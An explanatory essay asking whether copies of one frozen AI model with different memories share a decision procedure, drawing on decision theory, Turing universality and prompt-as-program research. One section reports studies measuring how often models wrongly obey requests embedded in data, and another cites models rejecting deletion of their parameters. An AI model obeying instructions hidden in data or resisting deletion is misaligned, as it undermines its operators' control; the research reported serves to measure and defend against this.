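# Whether AI agents that share weights but not memories run the same decision procedure

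## Twins, forks and stored programs

Decision theory studies how an agent ought to choose, given what she believes and wants. Some of its hardest problems involve two agents who reason alike. If Anna knows that Ben thinks exactly as she does, she knows something about what Ben will do, and theorists disagree about how she may use that knowledge.

Operators routinely run many copies of one AI model at once, all with the same weights. The copies then come to differ because each keeps its own notes on what it has seen and done. Whether they still reason alike depends on which part of the system is their decision procedure, meaning the part that takes them from a situation to a choice.

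### The twin dilemma

The standard case is the psychological twin prisoner's dilemma, which *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) uses to introduce the theory of that name. An agent and her twin sit in separate rooms and cannot communicate. Each must cooperate or defect, and both know that they reason the same way from the same considerations. The payoffs are in dollars, which stand for everything the agent cares about, so fondness for her twin doesn't affect her choice.

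| | Twin cooperates | Twin defects |
|---|---|---|
| Agent cooperates | $1,000,000 each | Agent $0, twin $1,001,000 |
| Agent defects | Agent $1,001,000, twin $0 | $1,000 each |

Causal decision theory (CDT) evaluates an act by its effects. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* defines it using probabilities of outcomes that depend on the act causally, not merely as evidence. A causal decision theorist defects because her choice can't affect the twin's, and defecting pays her $1,000 more whatever the twin chooses. Evidential decision theory (EDT) ranks acts by how good it would be to learn that one had done them. Its followers cooperate because learning that they had cooperated would mean the twin probably had too. Under functional decision theory (FDT), proposed by Yudkowsky and Soares, the agent treats her choice as the output of a mathematical function and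 asks which output would have the best results. Because the twin computes the same function, the agent considers only two outcomes, $1,000,000 each or $1,000 each, and cooperates.

Two causal theorists who play this game each leave with $1,000. The philosopher David Lewis knew this but still defended defection, however alike the players are and however certain they are of deciding alike. A player who defects gets $1,000 more than he would have got by cooperating, because the other player's choice would have been the same either way. Lewis's *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem* (1979) uses the same payoffs, and its main claim is that the dilemma is a version of Newcomb's problem. In Newcomb's problem, a predictor puts $1 million in a closed box only if she predicts that the player will leave a visible $1,000 behind. One way to predict a player's choice is to put a replica of him in a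 replica of his situation and watch what it does, and the other prisoner is a replica of sorts.

Evidential and functional theorists both cooperate with the twin but rely on different facts about her. The evidential theorist needs only a correlation between the agent's choice and the twin's, and Lewis calculated how weak it can be. Let A be the agent's confidence that the twin will match her if she defects, and B her confidence that the twin will match her if she cooperates. The expected payoff is then B × $1,000,000 for cooperating and $1,000 + (1 − A) × $1,000,000 for defecting. Cooperating has the higher expected payoff when the average of A and B exceeds .5005, which is barely above chance.

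FDT requires a different kind of connection. Yudkowsky and Soares say that when two physical systems compute the same function, the behaviour of both "subjunctively depends" on that function. Their example is a pair of calculators on opposite sides of the globe. Both show 7336 for 6288 + 1048, even if their makers designed them differently, and neither causes the other's answer. If a calculator in Paris and another in Tokyo both happen to be pink, that is a coincidence, because the one in Tokyo would still be pink if the owner in Paris had bought a green one.

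The calculators agree only because both are given the same sum. If one is given 6288 + 1049 instead, it still does addition, but the displays differ. The theory depends on the same condition. An FDT agent rules out her decision function giving different outputs *on the same input*, and the twins in the dilemma are stipulated to work from the same considerations. Copies of an AI model with different memories don't meet that stipulation. They can be described as one function with two inputs or as two functions, and neither description is obviously wrong. Yudkowsky and Soares say in a footnote that they would prefer agents to choose a policy, meaning a full mapping from possible observations to actions, rather than a single action. They set this refinement aside because it changes nothing in their own cases, though it may matter a good deal for players whose inputs differ.

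An agent can decide what to do even if she is unsure whether the other player computes the same function as she does. Suppose she gives this probability q, and otherwise takes the other's choice to be independent of hers. Compared with defecting, cooperating gains her $999,000 with probability q and loses her $1,000 with probability 1 − q. On the functional theorist's view, she should therefore cooperate whenever q is above one in a thousand, which is equivalent to Lewis's threshold of .5005. Less lopsided payoffs would raise the threshold. The calculation also assumes that there is a fact about whether the two players compute the same function, which some philosophers of computation would dispute.

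### Weights, context and memory

A language model is a neural network whose behaviour depends on its weights, a very large set of numbers set by training. Given a text, called the context, the network produces a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. A small program picks a token, adds it to the context and runs the network again, repeating this until the answer is complete. If the program always picks the most probable token, decoding is deterministic, meaning that the same weights and context give the same answer every time, apart from the effects of small numerical differences between machines.

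A frozen model's weights do not change while people use it, so an agent built on one has to store anything it remembers between sessions outside the network. Usually this memory is a store of text, from which the surrounding software copies passages into the model's context. The personal-agent system in *SemaClaw* (2026) works this way. For each call to the model, its software combines a persona file named SOUL.md (the agent's role, style and standing constraints), the memories it has retrieved, and a description of the current task, each under its own heading. The designers keep persona and memory separate because they expect an agent that mixes the two to change its behaviour unpredictably as its memory grows. But the network receives all the parts, including the headings, as one stretch of text.

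Forks are running copies of one frozen model that have come to hold different memories. They arise in ordinary ways. An operator may start two copies with empty memories and assign one to answer customers and the other to book travel. Or the operator may duplicate the memory file of an agent that has worked for a month and let both copies continue, so that they share memories up to that day. In *SemaClaw*, each agent's memory has a separate storage area, and agents that run at the same time share no retrieved content, even inside a single process. After a day of work, two such agents have identical weights but different notes, and neither can read the other's.

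Most of the existing dispute about what such copies have in common concerns minds and identity. *Where is the Mind?* (2026) compares views that place a language model's mind in the model itself with views that place it in a single running instance. The main objection to placing it in the model is that instances have no psychological connections to one another, and instances of one persona can hold contradictory beliefs at the same time. *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models* (2026) looks instead at the models' own answers. One of its self-descriptions ties identity to the parameters together with the agent's "reach", the tools it can use. With that self-description, models rejected the deletion of their parameters in 19 to 70 per cent of responses. Four of the five models did so less often than with a self-description based on the weights alone. If the answers depend on the description,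 they are poor evidence about which description is correct.

Knowing whether forks are the same individual would not settle whether they share a decision procedure. The prisoners in the twin dilemma are two people, each pursuing her own payoff, yet they share a procedure. Conversely, one person's way of making decisions can change a lot between the ages of twenty and sixty.

### One machine, two descriptions

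A closely related problem arose at the start of computer science. The machine that Alan Turing described in 1936 has a finite number of internal states and an endless tape of squares, each blank or holding one symbol. At every step, the machine scans one square and follows a rule that specifies, for its current state and the scanned symbol, which symbol to print, whether to move left, move right or stay put, and which state to enter next. In *Universality is Ubiquitous*, the logician Martin Davis (2013) gives a small example that tests whether a number is odd. The machine moves along the digits and erases them, entering state E after an even digit and state O after an odd one. At the blank square after the last digit, it prints 0 if it is in state E or 1 if it is in state O, then halts, so the input 943 produces a 1.

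The rules of such a machine are a finite text that another machine can follow. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Turing Machines* describes Turing's construction. He coded rules as strings of letters, so that state number 3 becomes DAAA and symbol number 1 becomes DC. His universal machine, U, has the coded rules of another machine, T, on one part of its tape. On another part it keeps a running record of T's situation: the contents of T's tape, the square T is scanning and T's state. To carry out one step of T, U takes the current state and symbol from the record and searches for the rule that begins with that pair. It marks what the rule prescribes, writes T's next situation at the end of the record, and repeats the process. U needs only a few operations on letters to do this, such as finding, comparing, copying and erasing.

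Let U(p, x) be U's output when p is the coded set of rules and x is the text the rules are applied to. Suppose p is Davis's test for oddness and x is 943. We can say that U worked on the pair (p, 943) or that the program p worked on 943. Both are true descriptions of the same marks on the same tape, and we don't have to choose between them as long as there is only one run to describe.

The difficulty arises when comparing two runs. A second run could keep 943 as the input but replace p with p′, a program that tests whether a number is divisible by five. U follows the same procedure in both runs in the sense that its own rules stay the same and only the tape differs. But p and p′ are different procedures by any ordinary standard, and p′ can't be used to find out whether 943 is odd.

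Davis argues that before Turing, people took the machine, the program and the data to be separate things, and that the universal machine, U, showed that "the distinctness of these three categories is an illusion". A description of hardware becomes a program when U follows it, and U handles that program like any other data. In a 1947 lecture, Turing applied the idea to real computers. One punches a description of the desired machine on the universal machine's tape, and a digital computer similarly holds the instructions for a problem in its memory, which makes it a stored-program computer. Lecture slides from Princeton University define both data and programs as sequences of symbols, interpreted either as data or as a program.

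No symbol is a program or a piece of data by nature, but within a given run of U the two still have different roles. U reads the rules and, apart from temporary marks, leaves them unchanged, while the record of T's situation grows. Someone who knew how U was built could point to where the program ends on the tape. A language model's context has no such boundary, since a note about last week, an instruction and a question are all tokens in one sequence. Theorists have proved that some networks of this kind can act as universal machines, but this doesn't show which tokens, if any, function as a program in a particular network.

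### Four test pairs

Let W be a frozen model, m its memory and d the text of the twin dilemma, which is the same for both players. W(m, d) is the answer, cooperate or defect, that the model gives with m and d in its context and deterministic decoding. Because decoding is deterministic, any difference between two answers must come from the weights or the memory. Like U(p, x), W(m, d) can be read as W applied to the pair (m, d) or as W-with-m applied to d.

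Four pairs of agents will serve as tests.

Pair 1 is W(m₁, d) and W(m₂, d), whose memories differ only in an irrelevant record. One memory contains a note that it rained on Tuesday, and the other contains a note that it was dry.

Pair 2 is W(m₁, d) and W(m₂, d), where the memories differ in a belief about the other player. In one memory, that player is a copy of the same model, and in the second, it is an unrelated program that usually defects.

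Pair 3: W(m₁, d) and W(m₂, d), where m₁ holds the rule "always defect in such games" and m₂ does not.

Pair 4 is W(m, d) and W′(m, d), which have the same memory but different weights, as when an operator switches to a newer model and keeps the old notes.

If any forks are twins, those in pair 1 should be. The record is irrelevant in the sense that it has no bearing on the dilemma, but even a note about rain could in principle change the answer, because every token in the context enters the network's calculation. Pair 2 is like a person who would have acted differently on different evidence, and few would say that new evidence gives her a new way of deciding.

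In pair 3 the note looks more like part of the procedure than like evidence, although its rule has an effect only if the network acts on it, and another network might ignore it. If the fork without the rule mistakes the other for its twin and cooperates, while the other follows its rule and defects, the cooperator gets nothing and the defector gets $1,001,000. In pair 4 the networks share a memory but have different weights, whereas the weights are the same within each of the other pairs. If the shared memory contains the rule and both networks follow it, they resemble two different computers running the same program.

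There are four views on whether forks of a frozen model run the same decision procedure. On the first, the weights are the procedure and memory is input, so forks run one procedure on different data. On the second, the weights and memory together are the procedure, so each fork runs a different program. On the third, two agents are twins if they compute the same function for the decision at hand, however much their weights or notes differ. On the fourth, a physical machine fits several abstract descriptions equally well, and no fact determines which of them is the algorithm it runs.

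## How a frozen network runs a program held in its context

An interpreter reads another program and carries it out, as Turing's universal machine does with the rules on its tape. Since 2023, computer scientists have shown that language models can do the same with text in their context while their weights stay fixed. These results make it reasonable to call a frozen model W an interpreter, but they do not settle whether the notes an ordinary agent keeps are programs for W.

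### Prompts as stored instructions

A language model reads a limited number of tokens at a time, so it can receive only finitely many inputs. *Memory Augmented Large Language Models are Computationally Universal* (Schuurmans, 2023) points out that this makes a deterministic model equivalent to a finite automaton, a machine with a fixed number of states and no tape to write on. A universal machine needs unlimited memory, so Schuurmans added it outside the model.

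"Memory Augmented Large Language Models are Computationally Universal" describes a system that connects Flan-U-PaLM 540B, a Google model with 540 billion parameters, to a table that stores strings of text under names. The entry named "op" holds the next prompt. A short Python program fills in any stored values the prompt refers to and sends the prompt to the model. It then searches the answer for assignments of new values, writes them into the table, and starts again with the prompt now in "op". The model takes the place of the processor in an ordinary computer, and the prompts are its stored instructions.

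Schuurmans programmed this system to simulate U(15,2), a universal Turing machine with only 15 states and two symbols, 0 and 1. He wrote one prompt for each state. In state A, for example, the machine leaves the scanned symbol unchanged and moves right, then enters state B if the symbol was 0 or stays in A if it was 1. The prompt for A gives the first outcome as the default and the second as an exception, and the model has to return the one that applies. Fifteen states and two symbols make 30 cases, but state F does the same thing for both symbols, which leaves 29. At temperature zero, the setting that makes decoding deterministic, the model answered all 29 correctly. Every step of U(15,2) is one of these cases, so the system matches the machine at every step on any tape.

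The weights never changed, but the success was fragile. Some other models failed, and Schuurmans couldn't get reliable answers to conditionals that had an "else" branch. The Python program also maintains the table and tracks the machine's position on the tape. Schuurmans restricted it to operations that a finite automaton can perform, so that universality would not come from the outside code alone. In *Autoregressive Large Language Models are Computationally Universal* (2024), Schuurmans, Dai and Zanini still consider this code a weakness of the earlier result, because it relieves the model of some of the computation.

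### One network for every computable function

Qiu, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Ask, and It Shall Be Given*, prove a more general theorem about transformers, the type of neural network behind most language models. It concerns computable functions, meaning those whose values some Turing machine can work out. According to the theorem, there is a single finite transformer Γ such that every computable function φ has a finite prompt π with which Γ computes φ(x) for every input x:

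readout(generate(π · tokenize(x))) = φ(x)

"Tokenize" turns x into tokens, and the dot joins them to the prompt. "Generate" is all the text that Γ produces before it stops, and "readout" extracts the answer from that text. The same network is used for every function, and the same prompt is used for every input to a given function. Γ can't have memorised all the functions, because there are infinitely many of them and it has finitely many parameters. Nor can the prompt list all the answers, because it is finite and a function can have infinitely many inputs.

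The prompt is a program in the ordinary sense. It lists instructions for a machine with two tapes: move one square left or right, write 0 or 1, jump to another instruction if the scanned square holds a certain symbol, or halt. As Γ generates text, it records the machine's steps and works out the machine's current state from this record. This intermediate text, known as a chain of thought, is essential, because earlier work had shown that transformers without it can't even compute whether a string contains an odd number of 1s.

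Qiu and colleagues constructed Γ for the proof rather than training it. They assumed exact arithmetic and a simplified form of attention, the operation a transformer uses to combine information from different tokens. The theorem therefore shows what one specially built transformer can do, and it doesn't apply to any model in use.

Γ is still useful as a clear case. Two copies with different prompts have identical weights but compute different functions, like two runs of Turing's machine with different programs on the tape. We can also tell where the program ends, because Qiu and colleagues designed the prompt's format.

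### From Llama 4 to a universal machine

Lewandowski, Machado and Schuurmans reach a similar conclusion about Meta's Llama 4 in *Universal computation is intrinsic to language model decoding* (2026), without using the table and parsers of the 2023 system.

Normally, a model reads the latest stretch of text and adds a token at the end. In extended decoding, a string of any length serves as memory. The model reads a few symbols at the front of the string and writes its answer at the back, and then the reading window moves forward by one symbol. An answer can be one or two symbols long. Two-symbol answers let the stored string grow, which is necessary because a universal machine may need more and more tape.

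This procedure closely resembles a Lag system, a model of computation that Wang introduced in 1963. A Lag system is a list of rules for extending a string. At each step, it finds the rule that matches the first few symbols, adds that rule's output to the end, and deletes the first symbol. With the rule ab → c, for example, the string abd becomes bdc.

Wang had already shown that Lag systems can be universal. Schuurmans and colleagues proved this more directly by showing that a Lag system that reads two symbols at a time can simulate any Turing machine. It moves symbols from the front of the string to the back, as if the string were a loop, and uses extra marks to track which square the Turing machine is scanning. The simulation is so slow that, by their formula, moving one square to the right on a string of 100 symbols takes 980,201 steps.

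Lewandowski and colleagues translate U(15,2) into a Lag system with 1,857 rules and 249 symbols. Fourteen of the rules turn two symbols into two, and the rest turn two into one. Llama 4 then only has to apply the rules correctly. Its system prompt, a fixed text that comes before every input, contains the complete list of rules. Each input consists of the codes for two symbols, each two tokens long. The correct answer is the code for the matching rule's output, followed by a code that means "halt". An automated search found a suitable system prompt, using the rules that the model had previously got wrong as feedback. With temperature zero and fixed random seeds, Llama 4 applied all 1,857 rules correctly.

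The rest of the proof is by induction. If the stored string is correct after some number of steps, the next input consists of the system prompt and the correct first two symbols. The researchers have already checked the model's answer to that input, so the next string is correct too. Llama 4 with extended decoding can therefore run U(15,2) on any input, given enough time and storage.

The team had previously obtained the result with Gemini 1.5 Pro, but outsiders can no longer verify it because Google has since deprecated that model. The team switched to Llama 4 because its weights are public, and wrote a new system prompt for it with the same rules. A text that works as a program on one network may need rewriting for another, which matters for pair 4, where an operator gives an old memory to a new model.

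The proof also contains more than one level of program. For Llama 4, the rules in the system prompt are the program and the two symbols are the data. Together, these rules carry out U(15,2), whose tape can hold the rules of another machine, T, and T's input. T's rules are a program for U(15,2), but for Llama 4 they are part of the string. Suppose two copies of Llama 4 have the same system prompt, and T tests for oddness in one copy and for divisibility by five in the other. The copies are running the same program at the level of the Lag system but different programs at the level of T.

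### Untrained networks and learned codes

Lewandowski and colleagues also tested networks with random weights. An untrained network can't follow written instructions, so they left out the system prompt and trained two auxiliary networks. The encoder gives each symbol a code, which is a list of numbers, and the decoder turns codes back into symbols. Training adjusted the codes but kept the random network frozen, until that network, given the codes for any two symbols that begin a rule, produced the code for the correct output.

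The researchers tried 30 random initialisations of three kinds of network, only one of which used attention. When the codes were 64 numbers long, every run found codes that worked for all 1,857 rules. Some runs needed only about 1,000 of the 20,000 permitted rounds of training. Each kind of network had to reach a minimum size for the method to work.

The trained parts do little of the computation during a run. The encoder translates the starting string and the decoder translates the result. In between, the software rounds each output of the random network to the nearest learned code and adds that code to the string. The encoder handles each symbol separately, so the random network has to combine the codes for a pair of symbols to determine what follows them.

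The choice of rules, however, comes entirely from training the codes. The rules of U(15,2) could not have come from the network's weights, which were random, or from a system prompt, because there was none. Almost every rule names three symbols, two to match and one to add, and picking one symbol out of 249 takes about 8 bits. The 1,857 rules therefore hold at most about 45,000 bits of information, and 250 codes of 64 numbers each can easily hold that much. The codes supply the rules to the random network, as the system prompt does for Llama 4. The random weights alone are therefore not the algorithm, because everything that makes this computation U(15,2) rather than some other machine is in the codes.

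Philosophers have raised a similar worry that almost any object could count as running almost any program, given enough freedom in mapping its physical states to computational ones. The learned codes are less arbitrary because each symbol has one code, which must work in every rule that contains the symbol and on strings of any length.

### Expressive power and programmability

Lewandowski and colleagues distinguish a network's expressive power from its programmability. Expressive power is the range of computations it can carry out given a suitable input, and programmability is how easy that input is to find. They conclude that training makes a language model programmable in ordinary language, so a person doesn't need to search for a special code. Training doesn't make the model universal, because random networks are universal too.

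Two agents can't count as twins just because their networks have the same expressive power. Llama 4 and a network with random weights are both universal, so by that standard they would share a decision procedure. An agent who faces the twin dilemma needs to know what the other player's network does with the particular text in its context, and she can't infer that from the network's universality.

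Universality guarantees that for every computation, some text makes the network carry it out, but it doesn't show that an ordinary memory file works as a program. Similarly, a laptop can run any program but also stores photographs that it never runs. The researchers found the system prompt for Llama 4 through a deliberate search and checked every case it had to cover. An agent's notes, however, accumulate as it works, and nobody checks how the model would respond to them in every situation where they might matter.

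A note can also work as a program on a network that isn't universal. A network too simple to imitate U(15,2) could still defect whenever its context contained the words "always defect". To tell whether a memory entry works as a program, we have to look at how the network uses it.

### Rules and facts in a memory file

Some memory entries state rules and others state facts. In pair 3, one fork has the rule "always defect in such games", which names a kind of situation and an action to take in it. The notes in pairs 1 and 2, about the weather and the other player, state facts. A fact affects a decision only when something else determines how to respond to it. An agent that believes the other player usually defects would defect too if it wanted only money, but might cooperate if it wanted to set a good example. This suggests treating rules as program and facts as data.

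However, an entry's wording does not reliably show whether it will act as a rule or a fact. A note recording that the previous operator told its agents always to defect contains a rule, but it may be there only as history. A series of facts can also act as a rule. Every prompt in Schuurmans's system opens with the same block of worked examples, which show conditional statements with their correct results. The block contains no command about how to treat conditionals, but its purpose is to teach the model how to treat them. Agents' memories often contain similar records. A log of ten games in which the agent defected consists entirely of facts, but a model that continued the pattern would behave as if it had read "always defect".

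A standard transformer's architecture doesn't mark the difference either. It first replaces each token with an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the token. *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* (Pant, Lohani and Kumar, 2026), a preprint by independent researchers, emphasises that a token such as "should" has the same embedding whether it comes from the developer's instructions or from other text. Headings like those in *SemaClaw* don't change this, because they are tokens too.

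Pant and colleagues compare this arrangement to the stored-program computer. Modern computers can separate code from data by marking regions of memory as not executable. Standard language models have no such mechanism, but they may still learn from the surrounding text which parts to follow and which to use only as information.

### How well models keep instructions and data apart

Zverev, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2024), in *Can LLMs Separate Instructions From Data?*, developed a way to measure this. They take a task s, some data d, and a short unrelated request x, which they call a probe. The model g receives the probe once with the instructions and once with the data. Its separation score is the average difference between the two resulting distributions of answers:

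sep(g) = E[ D( g(s, x + d), g(s + x, d) ) ]

D measures how much two distributions differ, and E is the average over tasks, data and probes. A model that joined the instructions and data into one text and ignored the boundary between them would score zero.

The full distributions are too large to compute, so Zverev and colleagues check whether a telltale word appears in the model's answer. In one example, the model must judge whether a text about a disappointing product launch is positive, negative or neutral. The text ends with a probe, a question asking what a group of crows is called. If the answer contains "murder", the model has almost certainly answered the question when it should have treated it as part of the text. Among cases where the word appears when the probe is in the instructions, the practical score is the percentage in which it disappears when the probe moves to the data.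 The test set contains 9,160 items.

| Model | Basic prompt | Best prompt tested | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | 13.3% | 30.8% | 97.0% |
| GPT-4 | 20.8% | 95.3% | not tested |
| Llama-3 (8B) | 30.8% | 49.8% | 98.4% |
| GPT-3.5 | 56.6% | 89.5% | not tested |
| Gemma-2B | 73.2% | 92.4% | 95.0% |

Fine-tuning (further training of the weights) greatly improved separation but made the models less useful. The seven models that Zverev and colleagues fine-tuned carried out an average of 50.0 per cent of the probes placed among their instructions, down from 67.8 per cent before fine-tuning.

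GPT-4 improved without any change to its weights. The better prompt labeled the task and the data and included a rule against treating the data as instructions. Whether GPT-4 followed a sentence in the data therefore depended heavily on other text in its context. Forks of a frozen model could differ in the same way if one fork's memory included advice about how to treat its other entries. In that case, the weights alone would not determine which entries work as rules.

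These scores are for models from 2024 and earlier, and current models may do much better. GPT-4 helped generate the test items, which may have favoured it. *SecOPD* (2026) notes that searching for a telltale word also causes errors, because the word may occur inside another word or a model may quote the probe without obeying it. That study therefore adds a language model as a judge when it uses the same items.

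In later work, Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues (*ASIDE*, 2025) built a distinction between instructions and data into the network itself. Their method rotates the embedding of every data token by 90 degrees, so the same word has one embedding as an instruction and another as data. Networks with the rotation had separation scores between 12.3 and 44.1 percentage points higher, depending on the model, than networks given the same kind of training without it. The rotation mostly had little effect on usefulness. When the researchers gave the probes in the data ordinary instruction embeddings, one model followed them almost twice as often, so the rotation itself made a difference.

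In networks without the rotation, a simple classifier could reliably distinguish instruction tokens from data tokens only after several layers of processing. The network infers a token's role from its context, and it makes mistakes. In Llama 3.1 8B, an internal signal associated with instructions was active on 12 per cent of data tokens and 39 per cent of probe tokens within the data. The rotation reduced these figures to 5 and 15 per cent.

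Even this method would not separate the rules in a memory file from the facts. It relies on the surrounding software to label each token, normally by its source, and "always defect" comes from the same file as the note about rain. A designer could label the whole file as either data or instructions. In pair 3, that choice might determine whether the fork with the rule obeys it or only takes it into account.

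## The view that the weights are the procedure and memory is input

Wei Dai's *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009) asks the reader to imagine being the decision algorithm of an AI. The algorithm has its own source code, S, and a string of bits, X, which represents "all of your memories and sensory data", and it must choose an output, Y. A fork fits this description closely, with the weights W corresponding to S, and the memory m and the dilemma's text d together corresponding to X. Two forks then run the same S and differ only in X.

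One of Dai's examples shows how a fixed S can give different answers as X changes. An urn holds five red balls and five white ones. Before each draw, S receives the list of balls drawn so far and must give the probability that the next one is red. The best rule is to divide the number of red balls left by the total left, which gives 1/2 at the start. After one draw, an agent that drew red says 4/9 and an agent that drew white says 5/9, though both follow the same rule. If their records were part of the procedure, every draw would give each agent a new procedure, and we could no longer distinguish learning something from becoming a different kind of decider.

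This is a good reason to treat memory as input, but it isn't enough to make forks twins, because the two agents at the urn give different answers and neither answer depends on the other. To make them twins, we need a decision theory that connects the choices of agents with different records, which FDT's central equation does not do by itself.

### What an FDT agent intervenes on

Yudkowsky and Soares define the action that FDT recommends as follows:

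FDT(P, G, x) = argmax over a in A of E[ V | do( "FDT(P, G, x)" = a ) ]

P is a probability distribution representing the agent's beliefs about the world. G is a graph whose arrows show which variables depend on which, including dependence on mathematical facts. The variable x stands for her observations so far, A is the set of actions open to her, a is one of those actions, and V is the value of the outcome. E stands for expected value, and argmax picks the action with the highest expected value.

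The "do" operator comes from Judea Pearl's work on causation. It sets one variable to a chosen value, recalculates everything the arrows lead to from there, and leaves the rest unchanged. A CDT agent applies it to her physical act, while an FDT agent applies it to a variable, or node, that stands for the output of her decision function. The expression in quotation marks names this node in her model of the world, and the same expression without quotation marks is the action she takes. Yudkowsky and Soares underline the inputs instead of using quotation marks.

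In Newcomb's problem with a predictor who is right 99 per cent of the time, both the agent's act and the prediction depend on this node. If she sets it to "take one box", the closed box is 99 per cent likely to be full and she expects $990,000. If she sets it to "take both", that chance falls to 1 per cent and she expects $11,000.

When a CDT agent observes something, she updates her probabilities, whereas an FDT agent changes the node on which she intervenes. Yudkowsky and Soares illustrate this with a version of Newcomb's problem in which both boxes are transparent. The first box holds $1,000, and the predictor puts $1,000,000 in the second only if she expects the agent to leave the $1,000 behind on seeing both full. The graph now has two nodes for the agent, FDT(P, G, full) and FDT(P, G, empty). An agent who sees the million intervenes on the "full" node. She expects $990,010 if that node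 outputs "take one box" and $11,000 if it outputs "take both", so she leaves the $1,000 behind even though she can see that the other box is full. Wolfgang Schwarz disagrees in *On Functional Decision Theory*. He considers taking both boxes rational because it guarantees $1,000 more, although he accepts that most people who do so will have found the second box empty.

The agent's response to an *empty* box stays the same throughout this calculation. She is one agent with one set of beliefs, but she can imagine changing her output at one node without changing it at the other.

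### Why forks have different nodes

Let x₁ be the observations of a fork with memory m₁, and x₂ those of a fork with memory m₂. The first fork intervenes on FDT(P, G, x₁) and the second on FDT(P, G, x₂). If these nodes are as separate as "full" and "empty", each fork will treat the other's choice as fixed. Each then gains $1,000 by defecting, so both defect and leave with $1,000, as two causal theorists would. A graph G with suitable arrows between the nodes could prevent this, but G is an input to the equation, and Yudkowsky and Soares call finding G an open problem.

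Memory may also change the agent's beliefs. If one fork's notes describe the other player as a habitual defector and another fork's notes describe the other player as a copy, the two forks have different P. The nodes are then FDT(P₁, G, x₁) and FDT(P₂, G, x₂), which differ in both P and x.

Yudkowsky and Soares treat agents with different distributions P as running different decision functions. In their smoking lesion problem, a lesion makes people love smoking and also gives them cancer, while smoking is harmless. The distributions of agents with and without the lesion differ only in how much value they give to smoking. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that an agent in this problem could be running either of two decision functions. When an agent with the lesion compares smoking with abstaining, she holds fixed her estimate of what the other function would output.

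If the equation is read this strictly, it creates a problem for one of their arguments for FDT. They describe an agent who values getting fit at $1,000,000 but gains $1,000 in comfort each time she skips the gym. Getting fit takes a few dozen visits. A CDT agent always skips, because going today won't make her go next week. An FDT agent goes, because she regards next week's decision as the same decision unless something relevant differs. But by next week she will have a week of new memories, so x will have changed and she will intervene on a different node. The argument therefore works only if something connects decisions made with different memories.

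### Choosing a policy instead of an act

The version of FDT that Yudkowsky and Soares prefer, described in the footnote about policies, offers a repair. In this version, the agent intervenes on FDT(–), where the dash leaves the input open. She chooses a whole policy and then applies it to her own input, so two forks who do this intervene on the same node. Yudkowsky and Soares think the change matters only in dilemmas with several agents, and a game between forks is such a dilemma.

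Dai's theory, later called updateless decision theory (UDT), went through the same revision. The original algorithm treats the world as a program and finds every place where that program runs S on the current input X. It then compares the effects of different outputs at those places. A world with two forks runs S once on x₁ and once on x₂, so when one fork considers changing its output for x₁, the other fork's output for x₂ stays the same.

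Dai had assumed that good choices for single inputs would add up to the best overall strategy. In *Explicit Optimization of Global Strategy (Fixing a Bug in UDT1)* (2010), he presented an apparent counterexample. Two copies of an agent, numbered 1 and 2, each choose A or B, and they win money only if they choose differently. If we consider each copy separately, it has no reason to prefer either letter. The policy "A if you are number 1, B if you are number 2" solves the problem. We could instead give each copy the right belief about what the other will choose, but then the coordination would come from those beliefs. *UDT1.01*, a later post on the theory, compares an agent's possible situations to players in a game who all want the same result. Such players can get stuck at an outcome that none can improve by changing her move alone, even though they could all do better by changing together.

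McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai’s Updateless Decision Theory*, states the revised version formally. For each possible mapping f from inputs to outputs, the agent calculates its expected utility:

EU(f) = sum over E of M(f, E) × U(E)

E is a possible history of the world, U(E) is its value, and M(f, E) is the probability the agent gives to that history if she implements the mapping f. Let f* be the mapping with the highest expected value. The agent calculates f* without using her input X, then returns f*(X). Forks that worked this way would do the same calculation and then look up different entries in f*, so memory would be input in the strictest sense.

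This also removes the difference in beliefs. LessWrong's *Updateless Decision Theory* defines the best policy as the one that is best according to the beliefs the agent had before making any observations. Memory determines which entry in the policy applies, but it doesn't change the beliefs used to choose the policy.

A drawback is that agents sometimes act against their interests as they now see them. In another of Dai's examples, an AI has $100 and a predictor tosses a coin. If it lands heads, the predictor asks for the $100. If it lands tails, the predictor pays the AI $10,000, provided that the AI would have paid on heads. An AI that has seen heads can only lose by paying. But if the predictor is always right, a policy of paying leaves the AI with $5,050 on average, and a policy of refusing leaves it with $100. An AI that follows UDT therefore pays.

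*Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment* (2026) suggests that such advice seems less strange when understood as "cooperating with your past self". Forks made by duplicating one agent's memory file share a past self, and both can ask what that agent would have wanted them to do. Forks that started with empty memories have no such shared history, and the closest thing they have to a common past self is the model before it had any notes.

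### Two forks and four policies

Suppose an agent must choose one of four policies for the twin dilemma before she knows which fork she will be, and each fork is equally likely.

| Policy | Payoff to fork with m₁ | Payoff to fork with m₂ | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 |
| Only m₁ cooperates | $0 | $1,001,000 | $500,500 |
| Only m₂ cooperates | $1,001,000 | $0 | $500,500 |
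| Both defect | $1,000 | $1,000 | $1,000 |

She chooses the policy on which both forks cooperate. In the original dilemma, the twins act alike because they run the same function on the same input. The forks have different inputs, so the same function could give them different outputs. The policy gives them the same output only because that pays best. If a lone defector received $3,000,000, the two mixed policies would be worth $1,500,000 on average, and forks with the same procedure ought to do opposite things. They would also have to break the tie between the mixed policies the same way.

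This result depends on ranking the policies by their average payoff. Suppose instead that each fork reads its notes, works out which fork it is, and ranks the policies only by its own payoff. The fork with m₁ prefers the policy under which only the fork with m₂ cooperates, and the fork with m₂ prefers the reverse. Each follows the policy it prefers, so both defect and get $1,000 each. Choosing policies leads to cooperation only if the forks evaluate them from a shared point of view, either because neither counts its own payoff more or because both reason as if they did not yet know which fork they were.

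### What the simulation sees

The philosopher William MacAskill describes the Bomb case in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*. An agent must take one of two open boxes. The left box contains a bomb that will burn her to death if she takes that box. The right box is empty, and taking it costs $100. A long-dead predictor simulated her and put the bomb in the left box only if the prediction was that she would take the right one. The predictor is wrong once in a trillion trillion cases, and left a note saying that she would take the right box.

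According to MacAskill, FDT tells the agent to take the left box, because if her algorithm output "left", it would also have done so in the simulation, and there would be no bomb. He finds this absurd because the agent can see what will happen with each box, and he thinks someone who faces no uncertainty should take the better option.

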